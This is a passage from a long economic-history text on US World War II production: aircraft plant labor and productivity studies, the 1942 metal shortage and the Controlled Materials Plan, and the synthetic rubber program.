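Managers also recruited people they had previously turned away. Willow Run employed no women in January 1942. A union official counted about 3,000 among its 30,000 workers that August, and at the peak there were more than 15,000, about 35 percent of the staff. Ford was slower to hire black workers. According to the same official, the plant still had no black women in August 1942, and its 425 black men had all transferred from Ford's River Rouge works. This slowness worsened Ford's labor shortage at a time when the company was sending recruiters to the South with bus passes to Willow Run.

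New workers needed simpler instructions, so Douglas Aircraft replaced conventional blueprints at its Santa Monica plant with three-dimensional cutaway drawings that beginners could read. The rest of the industry then adopted similar drawings.

Manufacturers also struggled to keep people at work. In the median aircraft plant, absences rose from about 5 percent of working hours at the start of 1943 to about 7 percent by the end, with a spike to 9 percent that December. On the day after Christmas, 26 percent of Boeing's employees stayed away. Women missed work nearly twice as often as men, and many had no one to look after their children. Strikes also increased, with 2.1 million American workers taking part in nearly 5,000 of them in 1944.

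Some firms found that better conditions helped. North American Aviation's bomber plant in Kansas City lost 8.2 percent of its hours to absence in January 1943. It gave workers more time off and rewarded good attendance, and by 1945 absence averaged 3.2 percent. At Marietta, Georgia, Bell Aircraft built hundreds of houses beside its new B-29 plant, ran day care centers and bused in workers from as far as sixty miles away. Neither case proves what caused the improvement, because both plants made several changes at once.

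### What more orders did to productivity

Ilzetzki studied whether a surge in orders makes a plant more productive. Simply comparing plants cannot answer this, because officials may have sent more orders to the plants they expected to be most productive.

Ilzetzki addressed this by using changes in the kinds of aircraft the armed forces wanted. Manufacturers' monthly reports to the Army cover 61 plants and 204 production lines, each making one model at one plant. He sorted the models into six broad types, such as bombers, fighters, trainers and transports, and predicted demand for each line from the output of the same type at all other plants. When the Pacific and Italian campaigns needed more transports, for example, transport lines received more orders for reasons unrelated to any one plant's efficiency.

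He then estimated, in simplified form,

growth in productivity over 12 months = β × predicted demand + month effect + production-line effect

while also allowing for each line's recent output. The month effect removes changes that affected the whole industry, and the line effect removes lasting differences between lines. The coefficient β is the percentage gain in productivity from 1 percent more demand.

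The estimate grew as the work developed. Ilzetzki's slides from July 2021 gave 0.2 percent, the 2023 draft gave about a third of a percent, and the appendix to the article published in 2024 gives about half. These are the 2024 results:

| Plants | Aircraft per labor hour | TFP |
|---|---|---|
| All | +0.51% | +0.50% |
| Low use of capacity early in the war | +0.28% | +0.27% |
| High use of capacity early in the war | +0.52% | +0.50% |

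A plant that received 10 percent more orders therefore built about 5 percent more aircraft per labor hour a year later. The 95 percent range for the first figure in the table is wide, roughly 0.25 to 0.76, and includes the 2023 estimate but not the 2021 estimate.

Ilzetzki calls the larger gain in busy plants "learning by necessity". Suppose a better factory layout costs $1 million. A plant with one shift can meet a surge in orders by adding a second shift for $400,000, so its manager keeps the old layout. A plant that already works nights and weekends might have to spend $2 million on overtime and extra repairs to meet the same surge, so the new layout is cheaper.

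His other evidence fits this account. He and his assistants searched newspapers and company reports for new mass-production methods, and found that nearly all the plants that adopted them had been using their capacity heavily. Only these plants sent more work to outside firms when orders rose. After a 1 percent increase in demand, the share of their hours worked at outside firms rose by about 10 percentage points for roughly a year. That increase seems too large to take literally, but its direction is as expected.

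The half-percent estimate depends heavily on the method. Without the predictions from other plants, Ilzetzki finds almost no relationship between demand and productivity, with estimates of 0.03 percent for aircraft per hour and 0.02 percent for TFP. One possible reason is that officials steered some orders toward areas with spare labor, where plants may have been less efficient. The half-percent estimate could also be misleading if plants making the same type of aircraft copied one another's improvements, since this could raise productivity and output together. Ilzetzki allows for the productivity growth of similar plants and still finds a gain.

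The difference between busy and less busy plants is less certain. It holds in most of his checks, but when he measures how busy a plant was a year earlier, instead of at the start of the war, the estimates become too imprecise to show a difference. The busy plants were also older, averaging about 11 years compared with 5 for the less busy ones. He tried to separate the effects of age and heavy use, but the predictions of demand in that test were too weak to do so.

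Faster production could also have meant worse aircraft. In 1943 Truman's committee confirmed that a Curtiss-Wright subsidiary had delivered defective engines. If plants had commonly sacrificed quality for speed, modification centers should have needed more workers to correct faults as factory productivity rose. Ilzetzki found no such pattern at the few centers he could match to a single plant.

### Experience and the Boeing plant

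Ilzetzki measured the effect of current orders. Lafond and colleagues studied how much of the fall in costs came from accumulated experience. In the version published in 2022, as in their earlier work, they concluded that experience and a general trend over time mattered about equally.

Because wartime output rose and then fell, researchers can separate the effect of experience on costs from the effect of time. Suppose a plant doubles its cumulative output in one quarter and its costs fall 12 percent. In a later quarter it builds almost nothing, and its costs still fall 3 percent. This suggests that time alone lowers costs by about 3 percent a quarter, so experience accounts for about 9 percentage points of the first fall.

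A summary of Lafond's talk in INET Oxford's *INET Researcher Seminar* concludes that governments can lower the cost of critical technologies by placing orders. The evidence supports this for about half of the decline in cost. The other half might have happened without more orders for the particular product, although the war may also have contributed to the general trend. Firms shared drawings and methods, and they had more reason to develop them when the whole industry had plenty of orders.

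These averages show little about what changed inside a factory. Mishina's *Learning by New Experiences* examines one in detail, Boeing's Plant No. 2 in Seattle, which built the B-17 bomber. Between Pearl Harbor and the end of the war, output per labor hour there rose 240 percent, while capital per worker rose 60 percent. With the one-third weight that Ilzetzki gives to capital, the extra equipment would explain a rise in output per labor hour of only about 17 percent.

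The workforce became less skilled, so greater skill cannot explain the rest of the gain. Many of the craftsmen who had built the early B-17s enlisted or became supervisors. Their replacements included the first women Boeing had employed in its factories, many of whom had worked there only a year or two when the plant set its records. The number of production workers stayed near 17,000 after February 1942.

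Mishina credits the way managers reorganized the work. Workers had become so crowded that they got in one another's way. Boeing closed the central storeroom for finished parts and kept only eight to ten days' supply in small bins near the workers who needed them. It also split the assembly area into many small sections so more people could work on the same bomber at once. Better drawings and templates reduced mistakes.

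Productivity improved most in months when orders reached a new record, which is why Mishina calls the process "learning by stretching". One plant is not enough to show that pressure usually has this effect, since a badly run factory might have fallen further behind. But it shows that a plant can improve greatly while its workers have less experience, provided managers record what they learn in layouts, drawings and procedures.

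### Starting a new plant

Knowledge of this kind can move to another factory. Douglas at Long Beach and Lockheed at Burbank built the B-17 to Boeing's design, as Boeing's own plant in Seattle did. *Second Source Manufacturing* (Johnstone 2022) compares the three plants by labor hours per pound of aircraft. Douglas and Lockheed needed fewer hours than Seattle had at the same point in its own production, and they converged on Seattle's learning curve. Both were established aircraft makers, which probably helped. Ford was also copying another company's bomber, but it was new to the work and designed its own tooling.

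Even this comparison, like learning curves, starts with the first finished aircraft, and Ilzetzki's production reports follow lines that were already delivering. He also left out lines that built fewer than 100 aircraft or ran for less than six months, which removes some of the least successful attempts. None of these studies can be used to estimate how long a buyer must wait for a new factory, or how often one fails to produce anything useful.

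A steep rise in productivity can be a sign of a bad start. Bell's Marietta plant began building bombers in quantity in early 1944, and by the end of the war its output per labor hour had risen sevenfold, about twice Boeing's gain. Much of the difference may come from Marietta's inefficiency in its first months, when the plant and its workers were new, whereas Boeing had already been building B-17s for years.

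In Ilzetzki's records, spending on aircraft factory buildings best predicts the floor space in use nine months later, which gives one measure of construction time. Willow Run was quicker, with sections of the plant in production five months after Ford broke ground. Regular bomber production began a year after that, and output peaked about 18 months later. At Willow Run, putting up the building took much less time than equipping it, finding workers and getting the parts to arrive together.

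## The shortage of steel, copper and aluminum in 1942

Willow Run and thousands of other war plants drew on the same mills for their metal, and in 1942 the mills could not supply them all. *Defensive War*, part of an official history of how the US government ran the war, reports that Congress appropriated almost $100 billion in the first six months of the war and another $60 billion in the next four. In the first half of 1942 the Army, the Navy and the other buying agencies signed more than $100 billion of contracts, which was more than the whole American economy had ever produced in a year. Munitions accounted for $68 billion of the total.

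Manufacturers had little reason to refuse war contracts. The government paid generously, the War Production Board (WPB) was shutting down their civilian work, and the contracts carried high priority ratings that seemed to guarantee materials. Some firms signed even when their plants were at capacity, hoping to expand later.

### Priority inflation

A firm with a rated order could pass the rating on to its suppliers, and they could pass it on to theirs. The Army and Navy Munitions Board's *Priorities Instructions* (1942) ranked the ratings from AA at the top, through A-1-a, A-1-b and so on, down to B-8. If two orders had the same rating, the supplier first filled the one with the earlier delivery date. If the dates also matched, it started with the one that had received its rating first.

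Suppose a mill can supply 100 tons of copper a month, and a tank maker, a shipyard and a radio maker each order 60 tons. If only the tank maker has an A-1-a rating, the mill fills that order and divides the other 40 tons by rank. If all three have A-1-a ratings, the mill goes by delivery date. The tank maker wants delivery on June 1, the shipyard on June 10 and the radio maker on June 20, so the tank maker gets 60 tons, the shipyard gets 40 and the radio maker gets none. The tanks may then be delayed for lack of radios. An official can fix this by raising the radio maker to AA, but the mill still has only 100 tons for 180 tons of orders, so the tank maker now gets 40 tons and the shipyard gets none.

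The government nevertheless kept adding higher grades. It had started with A, B and C, each with ten subdivisions. When too many orders reached A-1, officials split that grade into A-1-a, A-1-b and so on, then added AA and finally AAA. The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, needed its own special ratings. Landon-Lane and Rockoff (1996), in *The Paradox of Planning*, point out that an official who gave every contract the top rating could not be blamed for a late delivery. Each new grade therefore worked only until officials had given it to too many orders. This process is known as priority inflation.

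The War Production Board (WPB) let the Army and Navy Munitions Board assign military priority ratings, and nobody limited highly rated orders to the amount of metal available. The WPB allocated metal quarterly, but ratings did not expire. Officials began to call a top rating a "hunting license" because it only let a firm look for metal. In June 1942 manufacturers sent Washington as many as 130,000 applications for ratings in a week.

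### Stopped production lines and unneeded plants

*Full Tide of War*, a later part of the same official history, reports that scores and perhaps hundreds of production lines stopped briefly during the summer and fall of 1942 because materials had run out. Neither part counts the lost output, so the stoppages may have reduced output less than their number suggests. The worst shortage in mid-1942 was of steel plate, and on July 4 Roosevelt authorized Nelson to cut the shipbuilding program because of it.

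Part of the shortage arose because metal was in the wrong place. Inspectors found that some shipyards held steel they could not use for 18 months, while builders of escort vessels were short of it. Factories also ran ahead of schedule on easy products and fell behind on the difficult ones that had to go with them. In September a War Production Board analyst, C. W. Chambers, reported that manufacturers' stocks had grown faster than their sales since 1939. He blamed the reliance on priority ratings, and also the armed services, which had lent contractors money without realizing that they would use it to stockpile.

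New plants made the shortage worse, because they used steel and copper long before they produced anything. The WPB's Planning Committee, a small group that advised Nelson, warned in mid-March 1942, and again in May and June, that the country was building more factories than it could use. The WPB's April 1942 order required its approval for new plants, but it automatically approved projects that the armed services requested. Officials still stopped some projects, including a shipyard for the boatbuilder Higgins. They also set up a committee to cut back plants that could not start production by mid-1943, but it achieved little. *Defensive War* concludes that shortages and persuasion did more than formal controls to bring factory building back into balance. By then the government had paid for many plants that it could not supply with workers or materials.

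### The feasibility dispute

The Planning Committee, chaired by the economist Robert Nathan, had expected trouble. Its head of research was Simon Kuznets, a pioneer in measuring national income. The Civilian Production Administration's *Minutes of the Planning Committee of the War Production Board* (1946) show that at the committee's first meeting, in February 1942, Nathan presented an estimate that the country could make about $40 billion of munitions and war construction that year, out of a national income of $105–110 billion. The armed services and other agencies had already scheduled $47 billion. Nelson decided to try for $47 billion anyway.

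Kuznets finished a much fuller analysis in September. He mainly projected the recent growth of output and judged how long it could continue. Other officials compared the result with the supply of metals. Stacy May, the WPB's director of statistics, told the committee in October that copper was 26 percent short of requirements and aluminum 14 percent short. Kuznets warned against relying too heavily on such figures, because a shortage of metal was sometimes really a shortage of valves or motors, which might come from a lack of machines, workers or organization.

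The table compares the plans and estimates with later output. All the figures are for munitions and war construction, in billions of dollars.

| | 1942 | 1943 |
|---|---|---|
| Planned, as of September 1942 | 55 | 97, including work left over from 1942 |
| Committee's estimate, February 1942 | 40 | 60 |
| Kuznets's estimate, September 1942 | 45–47 | 75–80 |
| Actual output | about 44 | probably no more than 70 |

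(*Full Tide of War* gives the 1943 program as $115 billion, perhaps because it counts more kinds of military spending.)

Kuznets accepted that a very high target could push everyone to work harder, which was also Beaverbrook's reason for setting impossible aircraft targets in Britain. Kuznets thought a target somewhat out of reach would do no harm if the government could keep parts and finished weapons in balance as output fell short. But the government had no such controls, so an excessive program would leave it with factories without workers, components without matching parts, and weapons without ships to carry them.

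The Army's supply chief, General Brehon Somervell, rejected the analysis. The Hoover Institution's *Jim Lacey. Keep From All Thoughtful Men*, a review of Lacey's book on the dispute, reports that Somervell urged the WPB to reject the findings and suppress them. The review dates his memorandum to October, but the committee was already discussing his comments on September 17. He objected that the Army would have to recalculate its whole supply program, and he admitted only that it would probably reach its 1942 goals three months late. Thomas Blaisdell, a member of the Planning Committee, replied that planning for a three-month delay meant admitting that the goals were too high.

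The two sides also disagreed about who should be in charge. The committee wanted a supreme council that would set military strategy and production together. In May, Somervell had proposed putting the WPB under the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, but Nelson had rejected the plan.

In October Kuznets proposed a limit of $75 billion for 1943. He assumed that the government would protect about $49 billion for aircraft, merchant ships and aid to allies. Everything else would have to fall from $48 billion to $26 billion, and most of that cut would come from the ground army and new construction. On October 13 the WPB formally told the Joint Chiefs that the country could not carry out their program and asked them to revise it, leaving the choice of cuts to them. *The size of the U.S. armed forces during World War II* (2001) traces a key decision on their size to this dispute.

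The Army's own program for 1942 shows when the cuts came.

| Date in 1942 | Army supply program for the year |
|---|---|
| February 1 | $62 billion |
| April 6 | $45 billion |
| May 29 | $38 billion |
| September 1 | $40 billion |
| November 12 | $31 billion |

About 70 percent of the reduction came before Kuznets's September report, though after Nathan's first warnings. The final cut came with seven weeks of the year left and brought the program down to roughly what factories actually produced. For 1942, it mostly adjusted the target to a shortfall that had already happened. The October decision mattered more for 1943, because the services still had time to change their orders.

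### Did output prove the economists right?

Kuznets's September prediction for 1942 was close. *Full Tide of War* puts production about 10 percent above the February estimate of $40 billion, or about $44 billion, slightly less than he predicted.

The 1943 total has to be estimated, because the available series covers only munitions. The WPB's munitions figures, which Landon-Lane and Rockoff reproduce, are $31.6 billion for 1942 and $56.4 billion for 1943 at constant prices. Subtracting the 1942 figure from that year's $44 billion total leaves about $12 billion for war construction. Adding the same amount to munitions for 1943 gives a total of about $69 billion, which is an upper limit because construction was falling.

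The economists were right that the country could not produce $97 billion. Munitions output peaked near the end of 1943 at an annual rate of a little over $62 billion. Their February estimate for 1943 was probably too low, and Kuznets's September estimate was too high. May was also too optimistic about aircraft. He doubted that factories could build more than 112,000 in 1943, when the official goal was 125,000 and some planners wanted 131,000. Factories built 85,900, though these were heavier on average than earlier aircraft.

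This comparison can't show whether the cuts increased production. The government reduced its orders, so nobody knows what would have happened if it had kept the larger program. Stopped production lines and misplaced steel are good evidence that excessive orders caused waste, but they don't show how much more the smaller program produced.

### From ratings to allotments

The WPB tried the Production Requirements Plan before it found a lasting replacement for ratings, and made the plan compulsory for about 30,000 metal-using plants from the third quarter of 1942. Each plant reported its orders, its stocks and the metal it needed. Officials added up the requests, compared the total with supply and told each plant how much it could buy. This let them avoid allotting steel to a plant that could not use it because it had no copper.

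But the forms did not include production schedules, so officials could check a request only against the plant's past use, which favored plants already ahead of schedule. Ratings still governed the sale of parts. The paperwork was also slow. In early September, the WPB was still processing some third-quarter applications, and it did not expect to finish the fourth-quarter ones until the end of October.

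The military wanted control over materials to follow its own contracts, while the War Production Board wanted to keep the power to allocate materials. Blaisdell blamed both, writing, "We have wanted to prevent someone else from controlling."

In September 1942 Nelson brought in Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker who had chaired the Army and Navy Munitions Board. A WPB committee had just returned from Britain and recommended the British system of steel allotments. Eberstadt met privately with the rival groups, along with British advisers who had flown over to help. Nelson announced the result, the Controlled Materials Plan, on November 2.

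The plan covered only steel, copper and aluminum. It assumed that if the government controlled these three metals, most other production would adjust to them. It worked in these steps:

1. Each claimant agency, such as the Navy or the Maritime Commission, estimated how much of each metal its programs would need. There were seven agencies at first and fourteen by August 1943, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *interrelated methods distribution materials and fabricated parts* (1943).
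2. The WPB compared the estimates with the expected supply for the quarter.
3. Its Requirements Committee divided the supply among the agencies.
4. Each agency cut its programs to fit its share, then divided the share among its main contractors. An allotment number went with each contractor's share and served as a ration ticket.
5. Contractors passed part of their allotments to their subcontractors, who did the same with their own suppliers.
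6. The last buyer in the chain gave the number to a mill, which filled the order and reported the shipment to the WPB.

Anyone who cheated risked a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. Makers of common parts used in many products received their metal directly from the WPB, because tracing every part back to one agency would have been too hard.

In the earlier example, the WPB might now keep its allotments within the copper supply by giving 40 tons to tanks, 40 to radios and 20 to ships. Tanks and radios would each get two-thirds of the copper requested for them, and ships a third. The Army would plan for two-thirds as many tanks, so its contractors would have reason to order only two-thirds as many engines.

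The Requirements Committee had to make large cuts. These are Landon-Lane and Rockoff's figures for the fourth quarter of 1943.

| Metal | Expected supply | Agencies' requests | Allotted to agencies | Agencies' allotments to contractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon steel (million short tons) | 15.4 | 19.6 | 16.7 | 15.9 |
| Alloy steel (million short tons) | 2.4 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Copper (million pounds) | 345 | 450 | 364 | 331 |
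| Aluminum (million pounds) | 782 | 803 | 728 | 686 |

Requests for carbon steel exceeded supply by 27 percent. The War Production Board allotted more steel than it expected to have, possibly to keep pressure on the mills. The agencies then passed on less than they had been allotted. Some had overstated their needs or cut their programs, and others were probably keeping a reserve.

### What the plan improved

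The Controlled Materials Plan took partial effect on April 1, 1943, and full effect on July 1, eight months after it was announced. The WPB had to teach thousands of officials and businessmen how to use it, and Eberstadt's papers suggest that he struggled to find experienced staff. Nelson dismissed him in February 1943, before the plan took effect.

For decades, historians gave the plan much of the credit for American war production. The journalist Eliot Janeway wrote that it had "flooded the fighting fronts with firepower" and noted that munitions output had almost doubled between 1942 and 1943. Landon-Lane and Rockoff checked this claim against monthly figures. By July 1943, munitions output had already reached 86 percent of its wartime peak, so most of the growth came before the plan could have had much effect.

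They also ran statistical tests for sudden changes in the growth of total munitions output and of seven categories. Most categories sped up in January 1942, just after Pearl Harbor, and slowed in late 1943 or 1944. Only ammunition sped up in between, in February 1943, two months before the plan's trial period. In a separate test, they compared monthly growth before and after the plan, allowing for the number of unemployed workers. The estimated effect was positive in every category except aircraft, but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Each test used only about three years of monthly data, so they could have missed a modest benefit.

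The worst of the metal shortage had apparently passed by the time the plan was working, and the allotment figures are more direct evidence of this. In late 1943 the agencies left part of their copper allotments unused, which they would hardly have done if contractors had been desperate for the metal.

Landon-Lane and Rockoff compare the mobilization to a gold rush, coordinated mainly by high profits. Their evidence against Janeway is convincing, but the comparison overstates how well profits coordinated production. In early 1942, high profits had also encouraged firms to sign contracts they could not fill. The government then cut its programs, banned civilian products and stopped construction of new plants, all before the Controlled Materials Plan began. The plan's late start is not evidence of how much those earlier decisions helped.

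The plan may still have reduced waste. In the Maritime Commission's shipyards, output per labor hour rose about 12 percent between July 1943 and its first peak later that year. The plan could account for at most this gain, and longer production runs probably explain much of it. Stocks of steel in the yards fell to their lowest point in August 1943 but soon rose again. Aircraft officials avoided the plan's limits for about two quarters by overstating how much aluminum they needed.

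It also did little for finished parts. A shipyard might have all its steel but no valves, and synthetic rubber plants were competing for the same valves. Under the old rules, a motor maker with too many top-rated orders had to fill them in the order they arrived, so the Navy could receive electrical equipment for a ship that was a year from launching while the Army waited for something it needed urgently. In February 1943 the WPB began approving delivery schedules for the scarcest parts. It later tried to trace each part to the tank, ship or factory that needed it, but gave up most of this system in February 1944 because the paperwork took too long.

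### Where the extra metal came from

The country added far more new supply of some of the three metals than of others. The table gives rounded annual figures in short tons. The peak months are from Landon-Lane and Rockoff.

| Metal | 1940 | Wartime high | Production peaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminum, new metal produced | 206,000 | 920,000 (1943) | October 1943 |
| Copper, US mine output | 880,000 | 1.09 million (1943) | June 1943 |
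| Steel, ingot capacity | 82 million | 95 million (1945) | March 1944 |

Ending the aluminum shortage mainly required new plants. Banning aluminum pans could not have freed enough metal for the aircraft program, because the whole country had produced too little before the war. Output roughly tripled between 1941 and 1943 as the government-financed smelters opened. The Defense Plant Corporation had terms ready for new capacity in June 1941, and production peaked 28 months later, a period that includes the months Jesse Jones spent negotiating with Alcoa.

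Copper and steel grew much less. Copper output rose by about a quarter in three years, and steel capacity by about a sixth in five. Neither expansion had a single date of commitment, but counting from June 1940, when Congress began to vote large sums for defense, copper production took 36 months to peak and steel 45. All three peaks came early partly because the government was reducing its orders, and the mills could have produced more. The copper shortage led to substitutions, including the Manhattan Project's use of silver in its electrical equipment.

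The government got extra steel for weapons much faster by banning civilian products than by expanding steel capacity. Before the war, car and truck makers had used nearly a fifth of the country's steel, so ending civilian car production in February 1942 released roughly as much steel a year as five years of expansion added to capacity. Manufacturers soon used a good deal of it for military trucks and tanks, often in the same factories.

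Cars were the most important case, but during the war the WPB issued about 350 orders limiting or prohibiting particular products and another 400 barring scarce materials from uses such as chrome trim, most of them in 1942. At first, some WPB officials resisted. A WPB executive named Guthrie resigned on March 14 over delays in converting the makers of refrigerators, radios and other goods. The publicity helped speed up conversion, and by April 21 Nelson could say that it would be complete by the end of May.

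Some bans went too far. Railroads, mines and farms needed steel for repairs and machinery, and at times the military's demands left them with too little. A few locomotive plants switched to making tanks when the country needed locomotives more.

Ending the construction boom released metal too. In September 1942, Nathan and his colleague Fred Searls considered unnecessary building the greatest waste of resources. By the end of that year the government had completed most of its aircraft, ammunition and metal plants, so steel that would have been used for plant frames and machinery could go into weapons.

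The contribution of better allocation is the hardest to measure. The timing suggests that it did less to ease the aluminum shortage than new smelters did, and less to ease the steel shortage than the bans on civilian use did. It probably helped most in late 1942, when the government cut its programs and officials began to find the metal that firms had stockpiled.

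## Synthetic rubber

American mines and mills could expand the supply of steel, copper and aluminum, but the country grew almost no rubber. Early in 1942, Japan overran the plantations of Southeast Asia. Field (2025), in *The World War II U.S. Rubber Famine*, puts the loss at 97 percent of the American supply. About 70 percent of all rubber went into tires, which army trucks and aircraft needed. The United States had relied on one distant region for rubber, much as AI developers now rely on foreign chip makers.

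The United States used 781,000 long tons of rubber in 1941 (a long ton is 2,240 pounds). Its stockpile peaked in April 1942, as the last ships from Asia arrived, at 634,000 tons, less than ten months' supply at the 1941 rate. From 1942 to 1945 the country imported only 583,000 tons, little more than half of what it had imported in 1941. Synthetic rubber made up less than 1 percent of American consumption in 1941, according to American Affairs.

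### Why the country had so little

Jesse Jones, whose Reconstruction Finance Corporation (RFC) paid for many war plants, also controlled the rubber stockpile through a subsidiary, the Rubber Reserve Company. The company would pay no more than 18.5 cents a pound. Jones argued that if he offered more, growers would hold rubber back in the hope of still higher prices. Field doubts this, because the growers had spare capacity and feared that the United States would develop a synthetic. After a warehouse fire destroyed at least 15,000 tons in October 1941, Jones reportedly said it was a good thing the rubber was insured.

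Other countries had already shown that synthetic rubber worked. The German chemical company I. G. Farben began selling a general-purpose type, Buna, in 1936, according to Time's *Synthetic Rubber*. The Soviet Union had been making its own for longer. Standard Oil of New Jersey had acquired American rights to the German processes through a patent exchange with I. G. Farben. In January 1939, Standard began urging the American military to take an interest, according to Solo's *Synthetic Rubber* (1959).

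Standard wanted a subsidy or a guaranteed buyer, because synthetic rubber cost more than natural rubber and might not sell in peacetime. Patents were another obstacle, because Standard claimed that its patents covered the synthetics Goodrich and Goodyear had developed. Standard proposed a jointly owned company and then a licensing scheme, but had dropped both by April 1940 because it feared antitrust prosecution.

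The government's targets stayed small until after Pearl Harbor. A committee set the first target by asking companies how much synthetic rubber they were interested in making.

| Date | Synthetic rubber program (long tons a year) |
|---|---|
| July 1940 | Advisers recommend 100,000 |
| November 1940 | Jones rejects 100,000 and asks what $25 million would buy, perhaps 40,000 |
| February 1941 | Jones cancels the program |
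| May 1941 | Jones accepts 40,000 under pressure from William Knudsen |
| January 1942 | The WPB announces 400,000 |
| March 1942 | 600,000 |
| April 1942 | 800,000 |

When Jones canceled the program, his agency said the stockpile would last three years. Edward Stettinius had warned Roosevelt five months earlier that synthetic rubber plants would take 18 months to build. Roosevelt at first shared Jones's doubts, and American Affairs reports that leaders in Congress and the administration did not think the danger justified an expensive program. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, no one had started building a plant for butadiene, the main ingredient.

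### How the main synthetic was made

Natural rubber consists of long chains of isoprene, a molecule with five carbon atoms. Nobody could make isoprene cheaply in quantity, so chemists used butadiene, a similar molecule with four. Most of the American program went into Buna S, also called GR-S, for "government rubber-styrene". It took four steps:

1. One group of plants made butadiene, a gas.
2. A second group made styrene, which the chemical industry already produced.
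3. A third group combined about three parts of butadiene with one part of styrene to form long chains, a process called polymerization.
4. Tire factories milled the rubber, mixed in other ingredients, built the tire and heated it to harden it.

Butadiene was the difficult part, because it had no other commercial use and American firms had little experience of making it. There were two main routes. Refineries could remove hydrogen from butane or butylene, gases that come from natural gas and oil. Butane has ten hydrogen atoms, butylene eight and butadiene six. Alternatively, a plant could join two molecules of ordinary alcohol and remove water and hydrogen:

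2 C₂H₅OH → C₄H₆ + 2 H₂O + H₂

### Petroleum or alcohol

Standard designed the program around petroleum. Oil was the cheaper raw material in the long run, so a petroleum-based industry was more likely to survive in peacetime. It would also give oil companies a market for refinery by-products. In the autumn of 1941, officials expected alcohol to be scarce.

The case for making rubber from alcohol rested on speed. According to a passage quoted in Econlib's *Wartime Economic Planning*, distillers had idle capacity, other countries had used the process for years, and it was unlikely to compete with aviation fuel. Farm-state senators supported alcohol partly because distillers could make it from surplus grain.

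The WPB's plan of March 1942 assigned only 40,000 of its 600,000 tons to alcohol. In May, after finding distilling capacity they had overlooked, officials raised the alcohol share to 220,000 tons. Congress wanted to go further, and in July it passed a bill to create an independent agency that would make rubber from farm and forest products, with first claim on any materials it needed. Roosevelt vetoed the bill on August 6, warning that rubber plants would take steel plate from ships and tanks, and compressors from explosives factories. He also appointed a committee to establish the facts.

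### The Baruch committee

The committee was the financier Bernard Baruch and the presidents of Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Report of the Rubber Survey Committee* (Baruch, Conant and Compton, 1942) warned on September 10 that without corrective measures the country faced "both a military and a civilian collapse".

The committee based this on projected supply and demand. On July 1 the country had 578,000 tons of natural rubber and expected to import another 53,000 by the end of 1943. The armed forces and other essential users would need 842,000 tons in that time, even if private cars got no tires. Synthetic plants therefore had to supply 211,000 tons, plus enough to leave manufacturers with working stocks. The committee expected 400,000 tons of Buna S in 1943 if builders kept to schedule. It warned that a four-month delay would cut this below 200,000 and exhaust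 the supply.

Baruch and his colleagues found the administration close to chaotic. The government had relied on one part-time technical adviser, who had asked for a proper staff but not received one. In February the Soviet Union had offered to share its experience of making synthetic rubber, but officials had not taken up the offer. Even so, the committee recommended keeping every process already chosen, because changing course would lose more time. It also proposed raising planned Buna S capacity from 705,000 to 845,000 tons a year.

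Solo criticizes the committee for overestimating how far synthetic rubber could replace natural rubber. Rubber Reserve had told the committee that mixtures would need at most 10 percent natural rubber. At the end of the war, natural rubber still had to make up about 30 percent of the country's total rubber needs, and large truck and aircraft tires had to be made entirely of it. The first 200,000 tons of synthetic were therefore extremely valuable, but the last few hundred thousand did little for the armed forces and used steel that other programs needed.

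### The Rubber Director and the fight for parts

In September 1942 Donald Nelson appointed William Jeffers, president of the Union Pacific Railroad, as Rubber Director. Jeffers could give orders on rubber to the RFC, the Petroleum Coordinator and other agencies, and he divided the available rubber among its users. But he could not allot other materials, even to his own plants. According to *Full Tide of War*, he had to present the plants' needs to the WPB's Requirements Committee.

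This restriction mattered because rubber plants needed the same valves, pumps and heat exchangers as aviation fuel plants and escort vessels. Jeffers pressed his claims so hard that he clashed with the officials running other programs. Field reports that the rubber program usually got priority, but that Harold Ickes, who ran the petroleum agency, resented this and sometimes prevailed.

The synthetic rubber and aviation fuel programs both needed butylene as well as valves, so more valves would not have ended the conflict between them. Time's *The Die Is Cast* reports that refineries made butylene, high-octane gasoline and toluene (for explosives) in the same plants, while three separate agencies dealt with them. In March 1944 the Rubber Director's office admitted that more urgent programs had delayed some large petroleum-based butadiene plants.

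An attempt to save parts also went badly. In February 1942 planners proposed making "quick butadiene" with idle refinery equipment, but construction did not start until nearly a year later, when the refineries were busy. Several plants had to shut down to replace secondhand equipment, and the director's office called using it a false economy. The alcohol plants were simpler and needed fewer scarce parts.

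### Sharing patents

According to the Polymer Science Learning Center, Standard, Goodyear, Goodrich, Firestone and U.S. Rubber agreed to share patents and technical information through Rubber Reserve. The government could therefore build plants without first settling who owned each process. It also paid no royalties on Buna S, because Standard contributed its patent rights and the government seized those of I. G. Farben.

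The sharing was slower and less complete than later praise suggests. Under an agreement of July 1942, only Rubber Reserve could tell smaller firms how to mix Buna S for use in products. The WPB spent six weeks trying to get this information released. Solo also argues that the arrangement weakened the incentive to improve the processes. A company running a government plant received the same fee per pound and royalty whether or not it improved them.

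### Rationing tires and gasoline

Until the synthetic plants opened, America's largest reserve of rubber was the tires on its 27 million passenger cars, which contained about a million tons. Drivers were wearing them out eight times faster than they were replacing them. Since the beginning of 1942, the government had released almost no tires for ordinary motorists.

The Baruch committee recommended limiting cars to an average of 5,000 miles a year, down from about 6,700 in 1942 and 9,000 before the war. It saw gasoline rationing as the only reliable way to enforce the mileage limit, although most of the country had plenty of gasoline. It also called for a 35-mile-an-hour speed limit, which it expected to make tires last nearly 40 percent longer. Together the two measures would cut each car's yearly tire wear by almost half. In return, the committee wanted essential drivers to get more new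 and recapped tires (worn tires with a fresh tread), made mainly from scrap rubber. A public scrap drive that summer had collected about 400,000 tons.

Jeffers imposed the speed limit on September 26, and nationwide gasoline rationing took effect on December 1. The rules saved rubber but made it harder for people to get to work, including at Willow Run.

### Output and cost

The largest alcohol-based plant shipped its first rubber on March 31, 1943 (West Virginia Public Broadcasting, *March 31 1943 the First Buna S Synthetic Rubber Shipped at Institute*), 14 months after the WPB committed itself to 400,000 tons in January 1942. Smaller plants had made about 3,300 tons by mid-1942, according to ICIS's *History of the synthetic rubber industry* (2008).

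The figures below are rounded. The 1944 total for Buna S is an estimate based on butadiene production, and the 1945 figure is a range because Solo and ICIS differ.

| Year | Buna S (long tons) | Butadiene from alcohol (short tons) | Butadiene from petroleum (short tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1943 | 181,000 | 130,000 | 28,000 |
| 1944 | 640,000–700,000 | 362,000 | 196,000 |
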